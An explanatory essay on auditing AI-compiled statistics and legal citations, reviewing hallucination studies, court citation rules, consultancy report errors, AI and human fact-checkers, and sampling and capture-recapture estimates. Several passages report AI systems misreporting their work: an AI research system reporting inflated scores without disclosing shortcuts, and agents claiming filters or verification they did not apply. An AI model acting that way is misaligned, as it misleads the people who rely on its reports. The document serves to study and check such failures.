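Measuring an error rate requires a fixed set of questions and a check of every answer. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and colleagues, 2025) did this for three AI research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. All three retrieve legal documents before they answer, and some providers had advertised "hallucination-free" citations. The tools hallucinated in 17 to 33 percent of cases, less often than GPT-4 did without retrieval. The products have changed since, so these rates are now mainly of historical interest.

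The result also shows how a statistic can change as people repeat it. The study counted answers that were incorrect or misgrounded (citing a source that did not support the claim). *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026), a paper about checking legal citations, reports that the study found *fabricated* citations in 17 to 33 percent of responses, which is a much narrower category. Anyone who checked this reference would find a real study containing both percentages, and would have to read what they measure to notice the error.

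Newer tests give very different results, partly because they count different things. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems they had built from older models, including GPT-4 and GPT-5. The systems answered questions about the European Union's data protection law and a national civil code. Between 8 and 48 percent of answers contained at least one unsupported claim.

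The share of *claims* without support was much lower. When GPT-5 used a keyword search on the data protection questions, only 1.5 percent of its claims lacked support. But its answers averaged about 18 claims each, and 20 percent of the answers had at least one unsupported claim.

Das and colleagues also report a stricter measure, which counts only claims that the evidence contradicts. Every contradicted claim is also unsupported, so this measure should never be higher than the broader one, yet it is higher in 5 of 16 comparisons. The two measures may use different reference texts, but the stricter figures are hard to rely on without an explanation.

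Lawyers also make mistakes. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared three legal AI products and ChatGPT with lawyers on 200 questions about US law. The AI systems were at least as accurate as the lawyers, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the test did not include the market leaders, so it gives no newer results for the tools that Magesh and colleagues tested.

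*Benchmarking Legal RAG* by Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) contains the test closest to compiling a statistic. Lawyers often need a survey of which of the 50 US states have a particular rule. The US Department of Labor publishes such a survey on unemployment insurance, which takes its attorneys more than six months to compile. The team turned it into 1,647 yes-or-no questions and put them to two commercial survey tools and to STARA, a research tool that some of the researchers had helped develop.

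Westlaw's and Lexis's tools had similar scores, answering 58 and 64 percent of the questions correctly, but they made opposite mistakes. The last column estimates how many states each tool would list if 20 states had the rule, using these average rates and the count formula from the first section.

| Tool | Precision | Coverage | States listed (true number: 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 50% | 91% | 36 |
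| Lexis+ AI | 69% | 29% | 8 |
| STARA | 76% | 87% | 23 |

Westlaw's tool would tend to give users far too high a figure for how common a rule was, and Lexis's tool would tend to give far too low a figure. Answering yes to every question would have produced a higher F1 than either tool. The comparison put Westlaw at some disadvantage because its tool accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to shorten the background information.

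The official survey also had gaps. It listed ten states with self-employment assistance, which lets unemployed people start a business while they receive benefits. STARA found nine of those and five more. Maryland and Vermont had active programs, California and Washington had laws that allowed one, and Minnesota had an equivalent program under another name. The survey's method also covers states that have only a law, but a count of active programs would have to leave some of these states out.

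Afane and colleagues corrected for such gaps, which raised STARA's measured accuracy from 83 to 92 percent. They focused on STARA's apparent errors and did not recheck the other tools in the same way, so the 92 percent should not be compared with the other tools' 58 and 64 percent. STARA's uncorrected 83 percent is the fairer comparison.

### Four questions to ask about a source

Lawyers check a citation in a sensible order, beginning with the questions that take the least time. The same order works for a statistic.

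| Question | For a court case | For a statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | Look up the citation in a case database | Open the page or find the record in an official register |
| Is it the right one? | Compare the names, court and date | Compare the product, company and date |
| Does it say this? | Read the passage | Find the figure and check what it measures |
| Is it still good law? | Look for later decisions that overturned it | Look for a revision, correction or withdrawal |

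Software can do much of the first step. Hicks, who writes for the nonprofit that runs CourtListener, describes a service that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in the archive. The result depends on how complete the archive is, which is the main point of *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, so a failed lookup is only a reason to check further, as with academic references.

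Searching a database's full text for a case name can make a fake case seem real. Castel's opinion discusses "Varghese" at length and attaches a copy of it, so the search can find the fake case in a genuine court document. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how legal databases now represent such cases. Invented statistics can spread in the same way when articles quote them to debunk them, because an agent may retrieve the number and miss that the article calls it false.

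Asking the second question would have exposed "Petersen v. Iran Air", because its identifiers all led to other cases. A made-up recall number may similarly lead to a recall of another device.

The third question takes the most work, since someone has to read the source. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real case supports a claim only if it has the right jurisdiction, date and type of proceeding. Statistics have similar limits, since a page may contain the number 14 but use it for Class I recalls only, or for a different year or country. The auditor therefore has to compare the definition, place and period as well as the number.

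To answer the fourth question, lawyers can use a citator, a service that records whether later decisions have overturned or weakened a case. This check still matters with good models. Hicks describes research by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Statistics rarely have a citator, so the auditor has to find the publisher's latest release. Doing so would have caught ChatGPT's outdated figure for British growth in early 1973.

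A compiled count also needs a fifth check, for missing entries. Every state that Lexis's tool listed could pass the other four checks, and the list would still be much too short. In court, the other side has a reason to look for cases that a brief leaves out.

### What courts require

Rule 11, a general rule in US federal courts, was already in force when Schwartz filed his brief. Anyone who signs a filing certifies under the rule that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their legal claims. Castel held that a fake opinion does not count as existing law.

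Some courts have since added rules about AI or citations. Florida's rule, which accompanies the state supreme court's *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026), took effect on 15 June 2026. Everyone who signs a filing, including people without a lawyer, now represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. The rule applies whether or not anyone used AI, and it replaces several local Florida courts' requirements that people disclose their use of AI and certify that their filings were accurate.

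The rule is strict about whether a cited case exists and less clear about whether the case must support the point. A signer must have good grounds for the document "to the best of the signer's knowledge", but the new clause about authorities has no such qualification. A court could therefore penalize someone who sincerely believed that a fake case was real. The rule does not define "accurately cited", which could mean only that the name and number are right, or also that the case supports the point.

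New York's rule focuses more directly on AI. According to NY Daily Record (2026), lawyers and parties who plan to use AI must understand what it can and can't do, and must make sure their submissions contain no fictitious authorities. Vaquill reports that the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered but rejected a certification rule for AI. Another appeals court required one firm it had punished to provide certifications for two years.

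There is little direct evidence that certification reduces errors. Pfefferkorn notes that invented cases kept appearing despite training for lawyers and court orders about AI, and she expects some lawyers to certify that they understand the risk and file a false citation anyway. Scientific American describes an Alabama lawyer who promised not to cite a made-up case again, then cited nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence. In a Mississippi case in Charlotin's database, the firm had misused AI in at least five other cases even though its lawyers had attended training.

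These examples show that certification and training can fail, but not how often they work, because the database omits lawyers who checked a brief and removed a fake case. The decline during 2026 does not show this either, because it began before Florida's rule took effect and AI models improved during the same period. A better test would check every citation in random samples of filings from Florida courts that required certification before June 2026 and from those that did not.

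The Mississippi court also ordered an audit of all the firm's past filings, which should provide better evidence than another promise. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a requirement to attach the source page and relevant passage to every row. An agent told only to "verify all figures" can simply say that it has, much as ChatGPT gave its assurance about "Varghese".

### Reports without an opponent

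Consultancy reports can contain the same kinds of false citation, but nobody has a formal duty to check for them on behalf of an opposing side. Two Deloitte reports became public examples in 2025.

The first report, written for Australia's employment department, reviewed the system that penalizes people on unemployment benefits who don't meet their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000, and the department published the report in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report attributed a nonexistent book to a law professor at his university. He found about 20 errors, including references to nonexistent academic works and an invented quotation from a court judgment.

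Deloitte corrected the report and agreed to repay the last installment of its fee. In the new version, it disclosed that its team had used GPT-4o for part of the work, which it had not mentioned in the original. The department said that the report's recommendations had not changed. Deloitte did not publicly confirm that AI had caused the errors, but the inference is strong because citing nonexistent works by real academics is a typical error of language models.

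The second report was a health workforce plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, which paid almost C$1.6 million for it. In November 2025, six months after the report's release, The Independent, a local news outlet, found at least four false citations in it. Some attributed nonexistent papers to real researchers. Deloitte said that it stood by its recommendations and would correct the citations. It denied using AI to write the report, but acknowledged using AI "selectively" to support a few research citations.

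In both cases, the client or the firm said the main findings were unaffected. This may be true, since an argument can be sound even if one of its references is false. But a reader cannot confirm it from the corrected references alone. They would have to find every conclusion that relied on a false source and check whether the remaining evidence still supported it. For example, if a report estimated a shortage of nurses from three studies and one did not exist, the reader would have to recalculate the estimate from the other two.

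KPMG, another large consulting firm, withdrew a report in 2026. GPTZero, which sells detection software, examined 45 of the report's citations. GPTZero benefits commercially from finding errors in a well-known firm's work, so an auditor should look up each reference it flags before repeating its count. As with the medical papers, an outside check can show that a cited work does not exist, but determining whether an AI system or a person invented it would take the firm's records or an admission.

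These reports differ from *Mata* mainly in the incentive to check them. Avianca stood to win its case by discrediting the brief, so its lawyers looked up the citations within two weeks. The judge could then demand copies and impose a fine. A government department that has paid for a report has less reason to look for faults in it, particularly if it agrees with the recommendations. The errors in Australia came to light because a reader happened to know the work of a professor cited in the references, and those in Canada because journalists investigated.

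Known cases in consulting are therefore an even weaker guide to the true error rate than Charlotin's database is for court filings. Consultants also write many unpublished reports, which outsiders cannot check. Checking in court has gaps too. For instance, a citation to a fake case is more likely to go unchallenged when neither side has a lawyer.

A table that an AI agent compiles for one user usually has no critical reader, because the user wanted the answer and may already like it. An organization that relies on such tables can partly make up for this by having a second person try to prove the table wrong. That person would ask for a copy of the source behind each row, as Castel did, and would also search for missing rows. It would help if they had no stake in the result. In Schwartz's case, his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief but reviewed it only for style, and trusted Schwartz,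 with whom he had worked for more than 25 years.

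## Studies of people and software that check the output

A second reader improves a table only if they notice its errors. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested people who should have been good at this, PhD-level specialists in fields such as public health and control theory. The specialists posed questions for AI research agents to write reports on, then judged individual claims from those reports.

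About a quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers created most of these by altering real sentences to make them false, for example by reversing cause and effect. The experts knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them.

Working alone, the experts judged 87 of the 143 test claims correctly (60.8 percent). Rejecting every claim would have scored 84 percent, because 120 of them were false. Only 23 claims were true, so at least 33 of the experts' 56 mistakes were failures to catch a planted error. They therefore missed at least 33 of the 120 planted errors, or 28 percent.

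### Letting agents challenge the answer key

Huang and colleagues let AI agents challenge the expert verdicts that testers usually treat as the answer key. When an agent disagreed with an expert's verdict, it submitted its own with evidence, and the expert decided which case was stronger. The researchers updated the key before scoring the agent. Three agents did this in turn, each stronger than the one before.

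| Stage | Test claims judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Experts alone | 60.8% |
| After the first agent's challenges | 80.4% |
| After the second agent's challenges | 85.3% |
| After the third agent's challenges | 90.9% |

The experts usually accepted the agent's corrections when it was right and rejected them when it was wrong. In the first round, expert and agent disagreed on 63 test claims. The agent was right about 40, and the experts accepted 32 of those corrections. It was wrong about the other 23, and the experts rejected 19 of those. Expert and agent were both wrong about another 16 claims, and the experts corrected none of them, presumably because a claim came back to them only when there was a disagreement.

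The gain may be smaller on ordinary reports. Most of the test claims were false, so anything that made the experts more suspicious would have raised their scores. But only 27 percent of the claims the researchers had left unaltered lacked support. The study also had no group that reconsidered its verdicts without an agent's help, so part of the improvement may have come from taking a second look.

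The researchers then replaced the expert with a second agent, which chose between its own verdict and the first agent's. In every pairing, the final verdicts were more accurate than the first agent's alone. A strong agent auditing a weak one did about as well as a weak one auditing a strong one. Huang and colleagues infer that an auditor is limited more by the evidence already gathered than by its skill in weighing it. For example, an auditor with two incomplete lists of recalls can merge them, but it can't add a recall that neither search found.

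They also built a checking agent, DeepFact-Eval, that searches for new evidence. It agreed with the final answer key on 83.4 percent of claims, compared with 58.5 percent for the best of four conventional fact-checking programs. The comparison favors DeepFact-Eval, because two of the three agents that had helped revise the key were versions of it. Even so, the best conventional program did no better than approving every claim would have, since about 59 percent of the claims were supported according to the key.

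### How often people copy data wrongly

Judging a claim about control theory is harder than copying a date from a recall page. Systematic reviews are a closer comparison, because researchers collect all the studies on a medical question and extract figures from each into a table.

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, asked 99 medical postgraduates in China to extract data from 20 clinical trials. For each trial, the students filled in four cells with the number of patients and the number with a side effect in each of two groups. Students working alone got 35 percent of the cells wrong. Most then compared their tables in pairs and discussed the differences, which reduced the error rate to 22 percent.

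Two independent readers should have done better. If errors were independent, and each pair always chose the right figure when one of them had it, the remaining error rate would have been:

0.35 × 0.35 ≈ 12 percent

The pairs must have shared some errors and resolved some disagreements wrongly. Comparing tables corrected many wrong numbers but did not reduce mismatches, such as a correct number entered for the wrong group. The researchers suspect that the students focused on the numbers and paid less attention to where each one belonged.

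These students were reading in a second language, and professionals probably do better. The table adds two earlier trials, one led by Buscemi and one by T. Li, as Zhu and colleagues report them. It also adds a newer comparison from *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025).

| Study | Method | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu | One student alone | 35% |
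| Zhu | Two students, after comparing tables | 22% |
| Buscemi | One person, checked by a second | 17.7% |
| Buscemi | Two people independently | 14.5% |
| T. Li | One person, checked by a second | 16% |
| T. Li | Two people independently | 15% |
| Gartlehner | People only | 11.0% |
| Gartlehner | AI, checked by a person | 9.0% |

The studies used different tasks, so only rows from the same study are comparable. Two independent extractions were slightly more accurate than one extraction with a check, but the gain may not always justify the extra work.

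Gartlehner and colleagues compared data extraction with and without AI on 9,341 data items from 63 studies. In the AI method, older versions of Claude extracted the data and a person then checked it, which saved a median of 41 minutes per study. Missed items were the most common error with both methods. Precision was about 99 percent, but coverage was only 89 percent with AI and 87 percent without it. Someone who checked only the filled cells would therefore have found few of the errors.

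Studies of data extraction errors can also misreport statistics. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) reports a "risk difference" of 21.7 percent between Buscemi's two methods, which would mean 21.7 percentage points. The actual risk difference is 3.2 percentage points. The 21.7 percent figure is the relative difference, and the paper's table labels it correctly. One reviewer had extracted the data and another had verified it.

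An agent counting such studies could also count the student trial twice. The journal version is by Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), and its first two authors differ from those of the 2023 preprint. Matching studies by author and year would therefore miss the duplicate, but both versions give the same trial registration number.

### Finding hidden faults with logs and code

A checker's success also depends on what it can see. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. Some of the systems' faults resemble silent sampling and proxy substitution, although neither system collected data from the web.

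The researchers looked for four faults: choosing easy test datasets, letting test data leak into training, misusing measures of success, and reporting whichever experiment did best on the test data. To detect leaks, they gave 20 or 30 percent of the test items a wrong label, so a sound method should have scored no more than about 80 or 70 percent. The AI Scientist reported 100 percent in three of 20 runs and 97 percent in a fourth. These scores arose because the system had used a subset of the data or generated its own, not because of a leak, and it did not always disclose this in its papers. In 16 of 40 runs of another test, it reported neither of the two measures the researchers had specified.

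For each type of fault, Luo and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Flash check 200 projects, half of which had the fault. They gave the model either the finished paper alone or the paper with its logs and code.

| Result | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51% | 74% |
| Faulty projects detected | 47% | 78% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44% | 30% |

With only the paper, the model did no better than guessing. (Kuznetsov and colleagues' figures of 55 and 82 percent probably come from another version of this study.) But the improvement is partly a result of the test's design. The researchers planted some of the faults by editing a project's code and logs, and the unchanged paper could hardly have revealed them.

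As with the tools that match references, most flags would be false alarms if faulty projects were rare. A newer model should do better, but someone would still have to check each flag.

### Measuring whether a claim can be traced

Logs are long, so two groups have proposed records that are easier to check. Rasheed and colleagues want agents to link every important claim to the passages that support it and to record where sources conflict. They call this claim-level auditability and propose four measures.

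| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path back to a source, divided by all claims |
| Provenance soundness | Citations whose source supports the claim, divided by all citations |
| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts between sources that the system reports, divided by all such conflicts |
| Audit effort | Average minutes an expert needs to check a claim |

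Suppose an agent lists the causes of 40 infusion pump recalls and records a path to a source for 36 of them. Its provenance coverage is 90 percent. If each of the 36 has one citation and 27 of the cited pages state the cause, provenance soundness is 75 percent. If the sources conflict on four recalls and the agent mentions one of the conflicts, contradiction transparency is 25 percent. If audit effort is three minutes per cell, checking a table of 160 cells would take eight hours.

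The first three measures cover only the claims an agent made and the sources it retrieved, so an agent could score perfectly on them and still miss half of the recalls. "Provenance coverage" therefore does not measure whether the agent found every item.

The paper argues for these measures but doesn't test them in an experiment. Its only example is a constructed one with three claims. In that example, a conventional system scores 0.33 for provenance coverage, 0.25 for soundness and 0 for contradiction transparency, while a system with full records scores 1 on all three. The definition of soundness is inconsistent even within this example. A caption explains the 0.25 as one valid citation in four, while the main text explains it as one traceable claim in four, although there are only three claims.

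Rasheed and colleagues also argue that better models would not remove the need for such records, since a reader must still be able to see which source supports a correct claim. This is convincing for compiled statistics, where a total depends on many pages. They anticipate the objection that the records would be too burdensome and reply that software could check them in milliseconds per claim, but they did not measure this.

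### Comparing the stated and executed calculations

In *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) consider agents that answer questions by querying a database. They propose that the agent first write a short plan, called an execution contract, which lists the tables, filters, grouping and formula it intends to use. Software can then compare the plan with the query that ran.

For example, an analyst asks which region had the highest revenue per active customer, excluding trial accounts. The agent may report that it excluded trial accounts when its query included them. It may still name the right region by luck, but the same query could give a wrong answer next quarter.

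Dutta and Moharir tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 database questions with each of three prompts, one of which required a contract. Between 46 and 59 percent of the correct answers came from queries that failed the check. These shares are very uncertain because the model answered only 20 to 24 questions correctly with each prompt. The software also compared each query with a reference query and sometimes rejected a valid calculation that was written differently.

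The paper's figures raise a more serious doubt about the check. Across the three prompts, 249 queries ran without crashing.

| Result of the check | Queries | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 122 | 31 (25%) |
| Failed | 127 | 35 (28%) |

Answers from queries that passed the check were no more likely to be correct than answers from queries that failed it. The check may have been wrong about many queries, or the scoring may have counted answers as wrong that were reasonable under another reading of the question. The experiment shows that a query can fail the check and still produce a correct answer, but it does not show that the check can identify reliable answers.

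Outside a test, the software has no reference query, so it can only compare the agent's plan with the query the agent ran. This would catch an agent that left out a filter it had planned to use, but would miss the agents that searched for used cars when the user wanted certified ones, if they had planned that search.

### Should AI check AI?

The main objection to AI checkers is that they share the writer's sources and errors. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) concludes that AI judges miss a defect when they cannot see the evidence for it.

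Separate searches don't fully solve the problem, because models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes one set of tests in which two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Chance alone would produce 33 percent if the questions had four options.

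Judges may also be biased toward answers from related models, according to evidence cited in *Pramana* (2026). The paper adds that measuring a judge's accuracy requires correct answers, and that if a stronger judge supplies them, its accuracy must be measured too.

The main argument for AI checkers is that they cost less than human experts. Building the DeepFact answer key took more than 400 hours of expert work for 944 claims, or about $13 per claim at the outside experts' rate of roughly $30 an hour. DeepFact-Eval cost $1.16 per claim at December 2025 prices. Checking ten related claims together reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim, but accuracy fell from 83 to 76 percent. At those prices, checking a table of 160 cells with DeepFact-Eval would cost between $34 and $186.

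AI judges can also match people on narrow tasks. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, asked 18 models whether research reports met specific written requirements. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 94.7 percent, and the human annotators averaged 94.5 percent. But the researchers had removed requirements that depended on missing outside information, so the study mainly tested careful reading and did not show that the models could tell whether a figure in a report was true.

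A judge with 94.7 percent accuracy would still raise many false alarms in a good table. If 3 of 160 cells were wrong and the judge was equally accurate on correct and incorrect cells, it would probably find all three errors but also flag about eight correct cells.

Song's experiment tested whether a second review finds more errors when a different model does it. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, which contained 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by Opus found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 percent.

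It is unclear whether this was because GPT-5.4 was different or because it was better at the task. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 alone did not find significantly fewer errors than the mixed pair, and a weaker model from another company was no better than a second review by Claude. The mixed pair still missed 43 percent of the errors. Song excluded one set of Claude reviews because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. The remaining Claude reviews lack raw model output, so nobody can confirm their provenance either.

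These results favor dividing the checks among ordinary programs, an AI checker and a person. Ordinary programs can check links, totals and duplicate identifiers without a model. An AI checker is most useful when it runs its own search and challenges specific cells, as the agents in *DeepFact* did. A person then decides the disputes. The person also needs to check a small random sample of the undisputed cells, because the writer and the checker may have made the same mistake. For these cells, the person can ask the four questions that lawyers ask about a citation.

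A person checking the output should look at the source before reading the agent's explanation. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tested seven models and found that the more accurate models' explanations did not make their errors easier to spot. People who rely on the explanation may therefore accept a wrong figure from a good model as readily as one from a weaker model.

Letting software apply a checker's corrections automatically is riskier still. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* warns that when a checker raises many false alarms, automatic revision can leave the work worse than no revision. It recommends verifying repairs with something outside the exchange between the checker and the writer. In a table of recalls, this could mean reopening the FDA's page for every cell the software changed.

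## A worked audit of a count compiled by an agent

*Deep Research on a Loop* (Afonso, Galiani and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), describes a way to have agents build whole datasets and keep the records an audit needs. One agent turns the research question into a codebook, which defines every variable and the answers it allows. It also lists the units to cover, such as countries, and ranks the kinds of source to use. The researchers then freeze this design. A second agent answers the same questions for each unit in turn and may not add variables or reinterpret the rules.

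For every answer, the second agent must record a word-for-word quotation, its exact place in the source, and a web address or page number. If it finds nothing, it records what it searched for and why the search failed. It also labels each answer, for example as "answered", "inferred" or "proxy used". The last label would show where a proxy was substituted, as long as the agent notices that it used one. Corrections go into new rows, so the old values remain available.

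The team tried the procedure on tax breaks in eight Latin American and Caribbean countries. The run cost about $21 at the list price of GPT-5.5. The agent consulted 129 sources and filled all 181 cells about laws and institutions, but only 16 of the 48 cells for the revenue lost to each type of tax break. Afonso and colleagues attribute the gaps to their rule that a country's figures should normally come from the same report and year. That rule probably explains many of them, though the paper also describes gaps that cover a whole country because the agent found no usable source.

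The researchers have not yet validated the output. They did not run the check in their procedure, in which a separate agent rereads each source and judges whether it supports the answer, or compare the results with the published database they were updating. The trial therefore shows that an agent can produce auditable records, but not how many of the answers are right. An auditor might begin with the quotations, because there are only 136 for 181 answers and 19 extracted figures. Some quotations must support more than one answer, or some answers have none.

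The procedure works best with a closed list, such as "for each of these 50 countries, does this policy exist?", because the design names every country and the agent cannot overlook one. Afonso and colleagues consider it less natural for open questions that ask an agent to find every case of something. On such questions, including the example below, agents tend to cover only a sample without saying so.

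This example is invented, including its figures and the auditor's findings. A state health department asks an agent how many boil-water notices the state's water suppliers issued in 2025. Suppliers issue these notices when tap water may be unsafe to drink without boiling. The state has no central register, so the agent searches the official sites of suppliers, counties and state agencies. It reports 400 notices and supplies a table with one row for each.

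### Compare the definitions

The auditor first writes down what the department meant, then looks for each condition in the agent's searches and code.

| Condition | What the department asked for | What the agent used |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of event | Notices telling customers to boil water | The same |
| Period | Issued in 2025 | Web page dated 2025 |
| What counts as one | One incident | One web page |

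The agent's rules would include a notice from December 2024 if the supplier updated the page in January. They would also count an incident twice if the supplier posted an extension on a new page. The auditor keeps the department's definition and, in the next step, treats any row that doesn't meet it as bad. If the agent had counted all water-quality warnings, the auditor should stop and have it start again, because the remaining checks would only measure the accuracy of an answer to a different question.

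An AI reviewer can miss a mismatch of this kind even when it has the code. *Operating an Agent-Driven Dataset Factory* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) describes an automated system that published 14 datasets in about 82 hours, at a running cost of roughly $2.74 each. One dataset covers companies that won a first-stage research grant from the US government, and the task is to predict whether they won a second-stage grant within four years. Its documentation stated that no information about outcomes affected the choice of companies. But the code dropped companies that had later grants of an unknown stage, so information about outcomes did affect the choice.

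The AI reviewer had the complete code and noticed the exclusion, but approved the dataset. It had not received the full published statement. A separate review, given both the statement and the code, found that they contradicted each other. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka suggest giving the reviewer the complete statement and requiring every filter to match it. They have not tested this, but a person auditing a single table can easily do it.

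Their system also built a dataset on medical device recalls. A review found that the code could count a device as not recalled if its recall had no date. Nobody checked how often this happened. In the water example, the auditor should find out what the agent did with undated notices.

### Check a random sample of the rows

The auditor numbers the rows, has a computer pick 60 at random, and checks each against the lawyers' four questions. Three rows are bad: one concerns a notice from December 2024, one repeats an incident already in the table, and one cites a page that does not mention a notice. None of the three belongs in the count, so the estimated error rate is 3 in 60, or 5 percent. At that rate, a table of 400 rows would contain 20 bad rows and 380 real notices.

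The usual formula for a margin of error works poorly with so few bad rows. It gives 5 percent plus or minus 5.5 points, a range that extends below zero, which is impossible for an error rate. NIST, the US standards agency, describes an exact method for small samples and small numbers of failures. It excludes error rates at which a result as extreme as 3 in 60 would be very unlikely. This leaves a 95 percent interval of about 1 to 14 percent, so the table could contain between 4 and 56 bad rows.

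A clean sample would not prove that the table is clean. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the formula for a medical trial in which no patient has a particular side effect, and it applies equally to bad rows. If a share p of the rows is bad, the chance that n random rows are all good is:

(1 − p)^n

Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after a clean sample:

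p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9 percent

The first formula also gives the chance that a sample contains no bad rows when 2 percent of the table is bad.

| Rows checked | Highest plausible error rate if none is bad | Chance of missing a 2 percent error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 55% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 30% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 5% |

These figures are for a very long table. If the table has only 400 rows, a sample of 60 is slightly more informative, and the 30 percent figure falls to about 27 percent.

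The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognizes every bad row. The specialists in *DeepFact* missed at least 28 percent of planted errors. If this auditor missed errors at the same rate, the sample would contain about four bad rows instead of three, and the error rate would be closer to 7 percent. Water notices should be easier to check, but a second person could recheck some of the rows the auditor marked good to see whether any errors were missed.

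The sample must also be random, because the first 60 rows would probably come from the easiest sites to search, where the agent is likely to have made fewer mistakes.

### Estimate how many notices are missing

To estimate how many notices are missing from the agent's table, the auditor needs a second list that someone compiled without seeing the agent's. Suppose a colleague searches local newspaper archives and finds 150 notices that meet the department's definition, 120 of which are also in the agent's table.

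If the two lists are independent, the agent should have found the same share of the colleague's notices as of all notices. It found 120 of the 150, or 80 percent, so its 380 real notices should also be about 80 percent of the total:

total = 380 × 150 / 120 = 475

This is the two-list or capture-recapture estimate. Biologists use it to estimate animal numbers by marking some animals and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, derive it from the rule that the chance of two independent events both happening is the product of their separate chances. The estimate implies that 65 notices are on neither list.

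| | On the colleague's list | Not on the colleague's list |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's table | 120 | 260 |
| Not in the agent's table | 30 | 65 (estimated) |

With short lists the formula tends to be slightly off. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) uses a version with a correction by the statistician Douglas Chapman, which here gives almost the same answer:

(380 + 1) × (150 + 1) / (120 + 1) − 1 ≈ 474

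The auditor has to remove bad rows before using either formula. With all 400 rows, the estimate would have been 500, because rows that don't belong in the table would count as notices the agent had found. The auditor also has to remove bad rows from the second list. In the study of prediction markets, researchers used two methods to find betting markets about Africa or Latin America. One method missed 26 markets that the other found, but 24 of those were about sports or otherwise outside the scope of the study.

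Matching errors also change the estimate. If the auditor missed six matches because of different spellings, the overlap would fall to 114 and the estimate would rise to 500. Wrongly matching different notices would lower the estimate.

### When two lists share the same easy sources

The US government has used this method to check one of its own counts. The Bureau of Justice Statistics ran a program meant to record every death during an arrest. Banks, Couzens and Planty (2015), in *Assessment of Coverage in the Arrest-Related Deaths Program*, compared its 3,620 killings by police with 3,385 in a separate FBI file, for eight years between 2003 and 2011. The two lists had 1,681 cases in common:

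3,620 × 3,385 / 1,681 ≈ 7,290

The researchers made separate estimates for different groups of cases and added them up to get the published estimate of 7,427. Each list contained about half of the estimated total, and 28 percent of the killings were on neither list.

According to Banks, Couzens and colleagues (2015), in *Arrest-Related Deaths Program Assessment*, the team restricted both lists to killings by state or local police before comparing them, since the program also recorded suicides and accidents. The lists had no names or other shared identifiers for the dead, so the team considered a match only if the police agency, sex and year agreed, and then scored how similar the date, age and race were. It repeated the matching many times, so that doubtful matches widened the margin of error.

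Even so, the estimate was probably too low because the lists were not independent. In 26 states, the program relied only on the media to find killings. Ball and Lum (2015), in *BJS Report on Arrest-Related Deaths*, point out that a killing with media coverage was probably also more likely to reach the FBI. This makes the overlap larger than chance would produce, so the lists look more complete than they are. Lum and Ball corrected for this using patterns from five other countries and put the total at about 10,000.

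(The government report also has an upper estimate of 9,937, but this does not confirm the figure of 10,000. It allows for police agencies that sent in no data, whereas Lum and Ball's figure corrects for dependence among agencies that did. An agent could easily mistake the two for independent support.)

The same problem could badly distort the count of water notices. Suppose there were really 800 notices, half from large suppliers, whose notices get publicity, and half from small ones, whose notices seldom do.

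| | All notices | Agent found | Colleague found | Both found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large suppliers | 400 | 340 | 140 | 119 |
| Small suppliers | 400 | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 800 | 380 | 150 | 120 |

The totals for the two lists and their overlap are the same as before, so the formula still gives 475. Within each group, the lists are independent and the formula gives the right answer (340 × 140 / 119 = 400 and 40 × 10 / 1 = 400). The auditor should therefore make a separate estimate for each group, as the government researchers did. But the estimate for small suppliers is very unreliable because it rests on a single match. A second match would have halved the estimate to 200.

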